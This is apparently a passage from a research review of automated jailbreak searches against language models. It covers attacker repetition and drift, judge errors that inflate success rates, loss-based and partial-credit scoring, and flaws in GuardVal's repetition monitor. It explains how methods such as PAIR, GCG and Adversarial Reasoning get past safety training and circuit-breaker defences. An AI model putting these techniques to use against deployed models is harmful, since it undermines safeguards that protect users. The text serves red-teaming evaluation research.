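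The small agents repeated themselves much more than GPT-4.1, often resending nearly the same search query after it had failed. Their word-overlap scores approached 0.9 out of 1, and the gap with GPT-4.1 widened with longer runs and smaller models. Some overlap is normal in such tasks, so the comparison with GPT-4.1 matters more than the scores themselves. The scores agreed closely with both a measure based on meaning and the verdicts of a language-model judge, so the repetition was more than shared boilerplate.

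This is closer to red-teaming than paraphrasing is, and it suggests that small attackers are especially prone to repeating themselves in long searches. But the 7- and 12-billion-parameter attackers in the 2026 PAIR runs are larger than the agents in this analysis and were not trained to imitate GPT-4.1 as those agents were.

Long conversations may also lead a model to the same endpoint whatever the subject. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved towards a style and content typical of that model rather than of the topic. If attackers behave similarly, long searches for different behaviours would end in similar prompts. A tester could check for this by comparing the final prompts of searches across the test set.

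### Refusal and drift

Many models have learned to refuse requests to write jailbreaks. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. If a refusal uses up a round, the target looks safer than it is. Suppose a search has 20 rounds and each real attack has a 10% chance of success. The search would succeed 88% of the time with a real attack in every round, but if the attacker refuses in 85% of rounds, it makes only three real attacks on average and succeeds 26% of the time. The attacker's log would also contain many near-identical refusals, which someone measuring repetition could mistake for a lack of ideas.

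The refusal rate depends on the model and its instructions. PAIR got usable attacks from several ordinary chat models, including GPT-3.5.

Owiredu-Ashley tried to remove the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples of attacks. A pilot study tested the resulting attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, using five harmful requests. Each target had one conversation per request, for a total of only 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. Unlike in PAIR, the target had the whole conversation in its context. The attacker received the target's replies but not the judges' scores.

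The fine-tuned attacker still refused three times, always against Gemini, and Owiredu-Ashley warns that these refusals partly account for Gemini's resistance. They were a small part of the roughly 41 rounds against Gemini, however. The results were also too close to rank the targets, since the attacker succeeded twice against Claude and once each against Gemini and GPT-5.2.

In a shorter version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues describe drift in longer preliminary runs of 30 rounds. The attacker gradually stopped pursuing its goal and adopted the target's polite tone. Between rounds 20 and 30, it produced messages such as "Thank you for your thoughtful insights", which contained no attack. They attribute this to the training examples, which each contained a single prompt rather than a conversation, so the attacker had never learned to keep pursuing a goal as polite replies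 accumulated in its context. Limiting runs to ten rounds and explicitly instructing the attacker to stay on task reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

PAIR's attacker also reads the target's replies, but each reply comes with a score and a request to try again, which may help keep the attacker on task. Drift is harder to spot when the attacker keeps writing fluent prompts but asks for less and less harmful content, which can continue until the target has no reason to refuse.

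All four successes in the pilot came early, three in the first round and one in the second. In the failed conversations, the scores varied at first but settled near outright refusal by the later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues suggest that the targets had recognised the persistent attack and become firmer. The attacker's prompts may also have grown weaker, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Reading the late prompts and sending them to the target in new conversations would both help.

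### Small edits to a failing approach

An attacker model asked to improve a failed prompt starts from that prompt, and the easiest response is to keep its structure and change some words. Polishing was one of the tasks on which Wang and colleagues found cycles. Its τ was 0.86, slightly above the 0.80 for paraphrasing texts of the same length.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite and test their own system prompts. In one condition, Stroganov told the models to create a better version of themselves and let them decide what "better" meant and when to stop. GPT-4o never chose to stop in this condition, even in a run extended to 101 versions. At each step, about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were new, but the length stayed at 200 to 300 words. Version 50, which GPT-4o described as a significant improvement, had the same eight sections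 as version 49, with changes such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering".

These revisions would have scored as fairly different from each other on a measure of changed words. The written assessment that PAIR requires from its attacker could also overstate the differences, because a model can describe a change of adjectives as a new strategy.

To test whether the revisions changed anything, Stroganov generated answers under the old and new prompts and had the model choose the better one in a blind comparison. He counted a choice only if it stayed the same when he swapped their order. None of GPT-4o's 20 sampled revisions passed this test. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o was also the judge, and a judge that always preferred the first answer would produce the same result even if the answers differed. The side-by-side texts are better evidence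 that the revisions were superficial.

Other models responded differently to the same instruction. Grok-4 often added only a few words at a time, and its own judgements showed no reliable difference between versions in 12 of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 made its prompts longer and more structured, and preferred the old version in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3. Gemini 3 Pro replaced most of its vocabulary and invented a new persona at almost every step, so asking for improvement does not always lead to small edits. The two Claude models rejected about 70% of their own drafts and stopped after one or two versions, whereas GPT-4o rejected under 4% of its drafts across all its runs. Unlike an attacker model, none of these models had an outside score.

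An attacker that never changes its approach can do much worse than one that starts afresh each time, even if each revision is as good as a new prompt with the same approach. Suppose a fifth of fresh attempts use an approach that can work on a given behaviour, and a prompt with that approach succeeds half the time. Each fresh attempt then has a 10% chance of success, and at least one of ten succeeds 65% of the time. A loop that keeps its first approach for ten rounds also has a 10% chance in round 1, but its overall chance cannot exceed 20%, because four times out of five its approach cannot work.

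The Gemini results are consistent with this, but after the first turn the attacker both saw its earlier attempts and had to build on them. To separate the two effects, a tester could show the attacker the same history and ask for an entirely different approach. If the attacker still returned to its old approach, the history would be enough to cause the repetition. Otherwise, changing the instructions might be enough to prevent it.

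## When the score stops guiding the search, and what can replace it

Even if the attacker model never repeats itself, the search needs a score that shows which failed prompts came closest to succeeding. If every failure gets the same score, there is no basis for choosing which prompt to refine. A judge that accepts harmless replies as successes makes the search appear to progress when it hasn't.

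### When every failure gets the same mark

Suppose a search generates ten prompts in each round and keeps the best one as the starting point for the next round. If the target refuses all ten and the judge gives each the lowest score, the choice among them is random. One prompt might have a 2% chance of success and the others none, but the search would keep that prompt only one time in ten.

Sending each prompt repeatedly would eventually separate them, but it would take many calls. A prompt with a 2% chance of success needs about 150 calls to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which is more than PAIR's entire budget of 90.

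An attacker that receives only refusals may also drift from its task. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) observed in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* that PAIR tends to move away from the original request after a few refusals.

A finer scale does not solve the problem if the judge's scores still cluster at its ends. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) converted the "yes" and "no" probabilities from the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a public set of forbidden requests, into a score between 0 and 1. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

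### How an erring judge fakes progress

Suppose that no prompt can elicit a certain behaviour, and that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 23% after 5 attempts, 71% after 24 and 99% after 90. A 24-round search over a hundred such behaviours would report an attack success rate of about 71%, even though the target never complied. Its per-round success rate would stay at 5%, so the search would not appear to stall. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 90 attempts, the judge could accept no more than about one harmless reply in 1,750.

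A judge's error rate depends on the kind of reply it is judging. In Chao and colleagues' comparison with expert labels, Llama Guard accepted 7% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Yet it accepted none of Claude 2's replies in the main PAIR test, which could have numbered up to 9,000. Its errors must therefore be very rare on flat refusals and more common on replies that hedge or only appear to comply. A search that moves the target from flat refusals to these other replies will raise the judge's error rate. Variety also increases the risk, because near-identical refusals tend to get the same verdict, while each new kind of reply is another chance for an error.

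False successes also make up a growing share of all successes as a campaign goes on. Suppose a judge accepts every harmful reply and 5% of harmless ones. On an easy behaviour, where each attempt has a 50% chance of real success, the first reply the judge accepts is actually harmful 95% of the time. On a hard behaviour, where the chance is 2%, that falls to 29%. Because easy behaviours drop out early, the late successes that seem to show the search is still working need the most checking.

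Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked such successes with human raters. They ran attacks including PAIR, GCG and repeated sampling on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and an automatic judge picked out the replies that seemed harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 replies (22%) were harmful. Its printed percentages for harmful and harmless replies are the other way round, but it also says that higher ratings were less common, which supports the lower figure.

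Four other judges, tested on an evenly balanced part of this set, were right only slightly more than half the time. The title's comparison with a coin flip needs qualifying, because every reply in the set had already passed one judge, which excluded most of the plain refusals that judges handle well. But a search also stops at a reply its judge has accepted, so this is the relevant kind of reply for checking a reported success.

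Repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, gained the most from these errors. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people also found harmful. This correction is rough because precision is an average over replies, whereas the success rate counts behaviours, and a behaviour with several accepted replies needs only one to be genuine. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted replies per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. This raises the chance that at least one is genuine, but if nothing can elicit the behaviour, all of them will be false.

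Human raters did not find the replies accepted late in a search more harmful than those accepted early. They rated only accepted replies, so later prompts may still have succeeded more often. But the ratings undermine the idea that continued optimisation produces successes that are easier to judge.

### Why the reported result needs another judge

A search keeps the prompts that its judge scores as successful, including failed prompts that the judge scored wrongly. If the same judge then scores the final results, it will count those failures as successes again in the reported success rate.

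A second judge can remove most of these false successes. Suppose it also accepts 5% of harmless replies, makes its errors independently of the first judge, and checks only the reply on which the search stopped. The chance of a false success after 24 attempts then falls from 71% to 3.5%. If the search instead resumes whenever the second judge rejects a reply, the chance rises to 5.8%, and the tester needs a third judge for the report because the second is now part of the search.

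Judges share many of their errors. In the human-rated set, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on replies that the other three judges had all misjudged, and another's fell from 54% to 17%. On several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Agreement among judges therefore can't replace having people check a sample of the successes.

The choice of judge can change which attack looks best. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published attacks that spread a request over a conversation. They first scored each attack with its own judge, then counted only successes that three judges confirmed. Against GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, which moved it from third place to last. Crescendo's rate fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%, which moved it from fourth place to second. Requiring all three judges to agree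 probably discards some real successes, so the true rates may lie between each attack's two figures.

### Token probabilities as a continuous score

A tester who can see the target's token probabilities can rank prompts even if the target refuses them all. For each request, Sabbaghi and colleagues choose a fixed sentence with which a compliant answer might begin, and calculate the loss

L(P) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | P, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

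where P is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence, and p is the probability the target gives each token after the prompt and the preceding tokens. A lower loss means that the target is more likely to begin its answer this way. If one prompt gives the sentence a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a thousand, the target may refuse both nearly every time, but their losses are 13.8 and 6.9. The search can therefore tell which to build on.

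The Adversarial Reasoning method revises a set of written instructions that the attacker model uses to produce its prompts. It runs for 15 rounds of four steps each.

1. The attacker writes 16 prompts from the best instructions so far, and the program sorts them by loss.
2. A feedback model compares prompts from the sorted list and explains in words why some did better than others.
3. A third model rewrites the instructions to take account of the explanation. The second and third steps run eight times in parallel, which produces eight new versions of the instructions.
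4. The program scores each version by the lowest loss among 16 prompts written from it. It keeps up to 32 versions and can return to an older one if the new ones are worse.

The method includes a written explanation because the loss values alone were of little use to the models. In early trials, weaker models given the prompts and their losses could not reliably put the prompts in order. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore sort the prompts first and leave out the losses.

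They tested the method on 50 HarmBench requests and checked the successes by hand. With Mixtral as the attacker, it succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama 3 8B, compared with 66% for PAIR. The rates were 44% and 22% against a version of the same model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. With the weaker Vicuna as the attacker, the method succeeded on 64% of requests against ordinary Llama 3 8B, compared with 20% for PAIR, a much larger gap than with Mixtral.

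The average of the lowest losses fell until about round 10 and then fluctuated slightly, so a continuous score postponed the plateau but did not remove it. On the model with circuit breakers, the loss stayed high even though the attack often succeeded. Successful searches had lower losses than failed ones, but they also started lower, before any feedback, so part of the difference must come from the behaviours themselves.

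Adversarial Reasoning found a larger share of its successes late than PAIR did. Against Llama 2 7B, 37% of its successes came after round 3. When Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR to 15 rounds, it found only two more jailbreaks after round 3, or 11% of its total. These percentages depend on how many successes came early, so the requests still unsolved after round 3 give a more informative comparison. The published rates imply that Adversarial Reasoning later solved about 11 of 31 such requests, while PAIR solved 2 of about 35.

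This is good evidence that the method stalled less than PAIR, but the cause is less certain because each round produces 16 new prompts and the study has no baseline of fresh attempts. The method needs about 1,900 loss calculations per request in addition to its 240 full replies. Each is a query to the target, so a fair comparison would give plain repetition about 2,000 calls too.

Sabbaghi and colleagues ran two further tests of the feedback itself. In the first, they measured how changes to the attacker's instructions affected its likelihood of writing each of its earlier prompts. Over 100 rounds of feedback, the changes generally favoured the prompts with lower losses, as intended. In the second, they gave the feedback model the prompts in the wrong order on ten tasks where the method had succeeded with the correct order after more than one round. The method succeeded on five of these tasks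 with the order reversed and on four with it shuffled.

Ten is too high a baseline for measuring the drop, because it counts only tasks on which the first run succeeded. The attacker writes its prompts partly at random, so a second run with the correct order would probably fail on some of them. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not report such a run. The test also left part of the method intact, since the program still chose among versions of the instructions by their real losses. That selection, along with repeated sampling, may explain why misleading feedback still led to success about half the time.

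Most testers of closed models cannot see all the token probabilities, so Sabbaghi and colleagues ran the search on open models and sent the resulting prompts to closed ones. The single best prompt from each search succeeded on only 10% to 14% of requests against OpenAI's o1-preview, depending on the open model. When they used the average loss of three open models and sent every prompt the search had written, the rate rose to 56%, compared with 16% for PAIR. The open models' loss was thus a poor guide to which prompt would work on o1-preview. It may have improved the prompts overall, but sending up to 240 of them per request would have raised the success rate anyway.

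### Partial credit and when to change strategy

A judge can also rank failures from the text alone by giving partial credit for near misses. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, use a judge called Jev, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a verdict. In one call, it assesses whether the reply refuses or complies and rates how relevant, specific and complete it is. Relevance and specificity have scales from 0 to 3 and completeness from 0 to 2, all of which the program converts to values between 0 and 1. The overall score is

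m = E × S

where E is the probability that the reply complies at least in part, and S is its specificity. A reply that almost certainly complies (E = 0.9) but offers only generalities (S = 1/3) scores 0.3. With some concrete details (S = 2/3), it scores 0.6. A strict yes-or-no judge might reject both, and the search would not know that the second was closer.

Geisler and colleagues give partial credit in another way. Their judge scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of a reply as well as the whole, so a reply that begins to comply and then breaks off still earns some credit.

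Partial credit cannot help much if the target only refuses. A refusal has a specificity of 0, so m is 0 however the target words it. Token probabilities can still rank two such refusals.

Tan and colleagues' method, JSB, runs six conversations, or threads, with the attacker in parallel. Each thread starts with one of four general strategies for disguising a request, and two more strategies are for improving a partly successful reply. After each reply, the program applies one of three rules.

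- If the score beats the thread's previous best and the reply engages with the request, the attacker keeps its approach and works on specificity or completeness, whichever is lower.
- If the score does not improve or the reply does not engage, the attacker switches to a strategy that the thread has not yet tried.
- If the thread has tried every strategy and is still stuck, it restarts from the best state that any thread has reached.

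The rules prevent the attacker from endlessly rewording an approach that cannot work, but they may also make it abandon good approaches too soon. Even with a good approach, new best scores soon become rare by chance alone, so the program would usually switch strategy within a few calls.

Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP (a tree search) and AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of stored strategies. The table gives success rates on 100 requests within ten calls to the target.

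| Target | JSB | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models (average) | 84.4% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 67% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66% | 62% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19% | 15% | 2% | 4% |

The success rates come from the HarmBench classifier, which none of the searches used, so the comparison avoids the error of relying on a search's own judge. But ten calls are too few to show much about feedback. If the six threads advance together, the first six calls are opening prompts and only four can be revised in response to a score. PAIR ran as 30 parallel streams, so its first ten calls would all be opening prompts. The program also sends the final judge only the reply that the method's own judge rated highest for each request. JSB could therefore have won through better opening prompts or a better choice among ten replies,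 even if its rules for changing strategy contributed nothing.

The rules have more opportunity to affect the result when the budget is larger. Tan and colleagues tested budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 calls. On the open models, JSB's average success rate rose only from 84.4% at 10 calls to 86.8% at 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 14% at 5 calls to 31% at 40, compared with 25% for TAP at 40. Even at 40 calls, restarts can have contributed little, because a thread must try all six strategies before it restarts, which takes at least 36 calls if the threads advance together.

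Tan and colleagues report no test that removes the rules one at a time, so it is unclear what the rules add. They varied only the attacker model and the score at which the search stops. When Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker, JSB's success rate on one open model fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. Adversarial Reasoning also had its largest advantage with Vicuna, so detailed guidance may help weak attackers most.

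When the search stops at too low a score, the HarmBench classifier confirms a smaller share of its results. With a stopping threshold of m = 0.5, the search used 6.7 calls on average and the classifier confirmed 83.2% of the results. At 0.8, it used 13.0 calls and the classifier confirmed 90.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 calls without improving the confirmation rate further.

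### Changing the objective

A score can be continuous and still measure the wrong thing. Adversarial Reasoning and GCG both use a loss that rewards a fixed opening to the reply, which Geisler and colleagues argue is a poor stand-in for harmful compliance. In one example, GCG found a prompt that made Gemma 1.1 7B begin with the desired words more than 60% of the time, but the model then gave a harmless answer. Models can also begin with a refusal and then comply. This would explain why Adversarial Reasoning often succeeded against circuit breakers while its loss stayed high, since the replies in those successful attacks did not begin with the chosen sentence.

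The fixed opening can therefore lead a search in the wrong direction. Suppose prompt A produces the opening 60% of the time but a harmful answer only 1% of the time, while prompt B produces the opening 5% of the time and a harmful answer, however it begins, 20% of the time. The loss is about 0.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so the search keeps A, the less effective prompt.

Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the expected reward over the replies the target might give:

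E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y a reply and R(y) the judge's score for it. If R(y) is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, this is simply the chance that the prompt elicits harm. Some trained attackers also receive a reward for novelty, but here the only change is in how the search measures success.

The method can't average over all possible replies, so it samples a few and uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning technique. Each sampled reply gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. The search then changes the prompt to make replies with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all the replies are equally harmless, every weight is 0 and the search again has no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore subtract a small extra constant, which at least pushes the search away from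 the replies it has seen. They also include the fixed opening as one of the samples to give the search a starting direction.

The method requires the model's weights, so it can be used only on open models or by developers testing their own. With the new objective, GCG's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, and from 2% to 23% on the version with circuit breakers. The paper's abstract reports 50% for the defended model, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended one.

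Most of the improvement on Llama 3 8B came from reusing what the search had found. Adding a random reply to the samples made almost no difference. Adding the most likely harmful reply found so far raised the success rate to 56%, and adding the target's most probable reply raised it to 73%. Even without gradients, when the search changed tokens at random and used the new objective only to choose among the results, it did much better than ordinary GCG.

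The same HarmBench classifier supplied both the reward and the reported success rate for these GCG results, so they have the weakness described earlier. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies. Their experiments with projected gradient descent, another attack that uses the weights, are a partial check because a smaller HarmBench classifier supplied the reward. The new objective raised that attack's success rate from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B but only from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B. The improvement therefore does not depend on using one judge for both purposes, although two classifiers from the same project may well share errors.

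## Detecting repetition from the change between rounds

Even with a good score to guide it, an attacker may answer every failure with a near-copy of its last prompt. A monitor can detect this by measuring how much the attacker's output changes between rounds, and instructing the attacker to try something different when the change becomes too small. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a monitor into an automated red-teaming system. It models the monitor on Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and on earlier methods that improve prompts through written criticism.

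The idea is attractive because comparing two texts requires no extra calls to the target. But GuardVal's version has serious flaws, and the evidence that it helps comes from a single case.

### From Adam to written criticism

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter, but it is noisy because each one comes from a small sample of the data. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, smooth out the noise with two running averages:

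m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

Here g_t is the gradient at step t, and β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly older values fade. Both averages start at 0, which makes them too close to 0 at first, so Adam divides m_t by 1 − β₁^t and v_t by 1 − β₂^t. It then changes each parameter in proportion to the corrected m_t divided by the square root of the corrected v_t.

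This ratio is useful because gradients can be positive or negative. If a parameter's gradient is +0.3 at every step, the ratio is 1 and Adam takes a full step. If the gradient alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, the values in m_t nearly cancel while the squares in v_t do not, so the ratio falls close to 0 and Adam takes small steps.

A tester who sees only text has no gradient to average. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses written criticism instead, and describes the term "gradient" as a metaphor. One model answers a question, and another criticises the answer, explains how the prompt should change and rewrites the prompt. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds, and GPT-3.5's accuracy at counting objects rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. TextGrad's momentum option, named after the averaging of past gradients, shows the rewriting model earlier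 versions of the text.

Later methods borrow more of the mathematics, though they don't always calculate it. *DLPO* (2025) gives a formula that uses a decay factor, such as 0.9, to make older criticism count for less, but notes that the factor has no explicit value in practice. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) describes a method that calculates a running average of each past prompt's accuracy and uses these averages to choose which prompts to return to. The averages reflect how well each prompt worked, whereas GuardVal considers only how much the text changed. However, they don't help with this choice if every prompt has failed outright.

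In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether written criticism behaves like a gradient. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In some runs, they told the criticising model that wrong answers were correct. A real gradient based on wrong answers should make the prompts worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly. They think optimisation mostly adds general instructions, such as "reason step by step", which help whether or not the criticism was right. Their main runs had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller one.

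### What REVOLVE added

GuardVal's closest predecessor is *REVOLVE*, a general method for improving prompts, answers and code. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on GuardVal, argue that TextGrad can stall because it reacts only to the latest criticism. REVOLVE therefore adds a loss term for the similarity between the current and previous responses. They compare this to second-order optimisation, which accounts for how the gradient is changing.

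The program lets the rewriting model judge what counts as similar instead of calculating similarity. It shows the model the earlier versions, with instructions to treat very similar responses as a sign of too little change and to avoid drastic shifts. The formula given for the similarity term divides the change in loss by the change in the prompt, so the term actually increases as the responses differ more in quality.

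The table shows some of REVOLVE's results. The first column of figures gives accuracy before optimisation or, for coding, the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Task and model | Before | TextGrad | TextGrad with momentum | REVOLVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Counting objects, GPT-4 | 92.1% | 94.2% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| School maths, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
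| Machine learning questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 57.1% |
| Machine learning questions, GPT-4o | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Hard coding problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 24% | 25% | 31% |
| Hard coding problems, GPT-4o | 38% | 51% | 49% | 52% |

The paper's abstract reports relative gains over TextGrad of 7.8%, 20.72% and 29.17%, all with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. In percentage points, these gains are 6, 9.8 and 7. With GPT-4o, the gains were between 0.6 and 1.5 points.

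The largest gain in points, which took Llama to 57.1% on the machine learning questions, came from a majority vote across the versions of its answers, not from better revisions. Its three successive revisions under REVOLVE scored 48.2%, 47.3% and 46.4%, all below the 51.8% it started with. TextGrad used the same kind of vote, but its three revisions each scored 43.8%, which suggests that they hardly changed. REVOLVE's answers were probably more varied, and voting works better when different versions make different mistakes.

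On the object-counting task, the running times imply that REVOLVE converged after one round and TextGrad after three. After one round, there is almost no history to track, so the improvement probably came from something else in the instructions. A small test on the same task supports this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced REVOLVE's instructions with a plain request for diverse responses, accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for TextGrad and 83% for REVOLVE. The test had only 100 questions, so each three-point gap is a difference of three answers.

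These tasks also differ from red-teaming because the criticism can point to specific mistakes in an answer. A refusal alone gives the attacker much less information about how to improve the next attempt.

### GuardVal's four roles

GuardVal divides the attacker's work into roles. The Translator turns a safety guideline into a forbidden question and writes the safe answer the target should give. The Generator builds a scenario around the question. The Evaluator rates how similar the target's reply is to the safe answer, from 0 to 1, and suggests how to revise the scenario. The Optimizer compares successive scenarios and adjusts the Evaluator's advice before the Generator uses it to revise the scenario.

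The same attacker model plays the first three roles. The main text of *GuardVal* also assigns it the Optimizer role, but an appendix describes the Optimizer as a separate mechanism, so it is less clear what the Optimizer is.

The Evaluator's advice aims to make the reply less similar to the safe answer and free of refusal phrases. These aims are a weak proxy for harmful compliance, because an irrelevant reply can meet both. A full GuardVal round also includes a second reply from the target after the Optimizer refines the advice. A round can therefore use two calls to the target, so GuardVal's round counts are not directly comparable with PAIR's.

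### How GuardVal measures change

The Optimizer's basic measurement is the size of the difference between the attacker's current output and its previous one:

g_t = ‖response_t − response_{t−1}‖

A small g_t means the attacker has barely changed its text. GuardVal puts g_t into Adam's two formulas in place of the gradient, with the same corrections for starting the averages at 0. The average m_t then tracks the typical size of recent changes, and Zhang and colleagues describe v_t as tracking the variability of those changes.

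They do not give values for β₁ or β₂. The table uses Adam's usual β₁ of 0.9 to show what happens when an attacker starts to repeat itself. The opening scenario counts as round 0.

| Round | Change g_t | m_t | Corrected m_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.066 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.20 |

The correction is necessary because the uncorrected average is lowest in round 1, when the attacker changed its text the most. However, the corrected average still lags well behind the latest change. In round 4, it is four times that change because the 0.40 from round 1 still has almost three-quarters of the weight of the newest value. If every later change is also 0.05, the corrected average does not fall below 0.10 until round 9.

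That is too late for most of GuardVal's searches. In its tests on misinformation, 53 of the 64 attacker-target pairs needed fewer than five rounds on average. A β₁ of 0.5 would lower the corrected average to 0.12 by round 4. A tester could also look at g_t directly. Long averages suit Adam because training a network takes thousands of noisy steps, but a jailbreak search may have ten rounds.

### The sliding window

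GuardVal also has an alarm based on a sliding window, a fixed number of recent rounds over which it calculates the mean change. The alarm goes off when

|mean_{t+1} − mean_t| > threshold

The program sets the threshold from the standard deviation of the changes in an initial phase treated as normal. Zhang and colleagues call this method objective because it does not depend on an arbitrary definition of a small change. They do not say how long the window and the initial phase are, or how many standard deviations make up the threshold.

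This rule detects shifts in the mean, so it misses a search that is already stuck and whose mean is no longer shifting. Suppose the window covers two rounds, the threshold is 0.10, and the changes in the table are followed by further changes of 0.05. The mean goes from 0.35 to 0.20, 0.075 and 0.05, and then stays there. The first two drops set off the alarm, but it doesn't go off again while the attacker continues to send near-copies. If the attacker repeats itself from the start, the normal phase consists of repetition and the alarm may never go off. Because the rule uses the absolute difference, it also responds the same way whether an attacker starts or stops repeating itself.

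An alarm would avoid these problems if it went off whenever successive prompts were much closer together than independently written prompts. Other methods monitor the success rate instead of the text.

### What the size of a change leaves out

The formula for g_t subtracts one text from another, which requires a way to turn texts into numbers. Zhang and colleagues do not say which distance they used, and the choice can determine whether the method detects repetition. The paraphrases in Wang and colleagues' experiments changed most of the characters but kept the meaning, so their edit distance from the originals would be large and their embedding distance small. An attacker that keeps rewording the same idea would therefore go undetected with edit distance but be detected with embeddings.

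A distance also has no direction. It is never negative, so a change and its reversal cannot cancel out as opposite gradients do in Adam. If an attacker alternates between prompts A and B, which are 0.3 apart, g_t is 0.3 in every round. The monitor would record steady change and miss the kind of two-step cycle that Wang and colleagues found. Comparing each prompt with all the earlier ones would reveal the cycle.

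v_t also does not measure variability, because it averages the squared changes without subtracting the square of their mean. If an attacker's changes are all exactly 0.4, v_t settles at 0.16 even though the changes do not vary. The omission is deliberate in Adam, and Kingma and Ba correctly call the quantity an uncentred variance.

If a reply already complies in part, adjusting one detail is likely to be more useful than starting over. A low g_t is therefore a sign of trouble only if the score is also flat, but GuardVal's alarm does not use the score.

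### How the numbers become advice

A language model can't apply a numerical update to a scenario, so GuardVal turns the numbers into sentences. Each sentence has a blank for a specific action, and the program picks one sentence for m_t, one for v_t and one for an "adjustment value".

The instructions for m_t are the wrong way round. The Optimizer instructs the attacker to alter its approach significantly when m_t is large, and to continue encouraging diversity when m_t is small, which is the sign of repetition. The instructions for v_t have a similar problem. When v_t is large, the Optimizer advises exploring various approaches because the impact has been inconsistent, and when v_t is small, it advises keeping the current approach and refining it. An attacker that sends near-copies has a small m_t and a small v_t, so it would be told to carry on much as before, while an attacker that tries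 something new every round would get the strongest demands for change.

One could defend the advice for a large m_t by arguing that big changes have not worked either, so the attacker should look elsewhere. This argument does not justify encouraging a stuck attacker to refine its approach.

Zhang and colleagues give no formula for the adjustment value. If it is the ratio that Adam uses, it cannot identify repetition, because that ratio does not depend on the overall size of its inputs. Kingma and Ba count this as an advantage for training, where the scale of the gradients is often arbitrary, but GuardVal needs the scale to distinguish small changes between rounds from large ones. An attacker whose changes are always 0.01 and one whose changes are always 0.40 would both have a ratio of 1, so both would be told to make a decisive shift.

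### Evidence from the main experiment

Zhang and colleagues had eight models attack one another and themselves in ten areas, such as misinformation, crime and insults. They ran each pairing three times and recorded the average number of rounds before a success. All these runs included the Optimizer, so they cannot show whether it helped.

The data also shows signs of errors. In the misinformation results, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B have identical averages as targets against seven of the eight attackers, including unusually high values of 10 and 13. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and one column may be partly copied from the other. These two models rank first and second for safety in that area, so an error would affect the top of the ranking.

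The ranking uses a measure called the Overall Safety Value. For model A, it is

OSV_A = (1/(N − 1))·Σ(R_{B,A} − R_{A,B})

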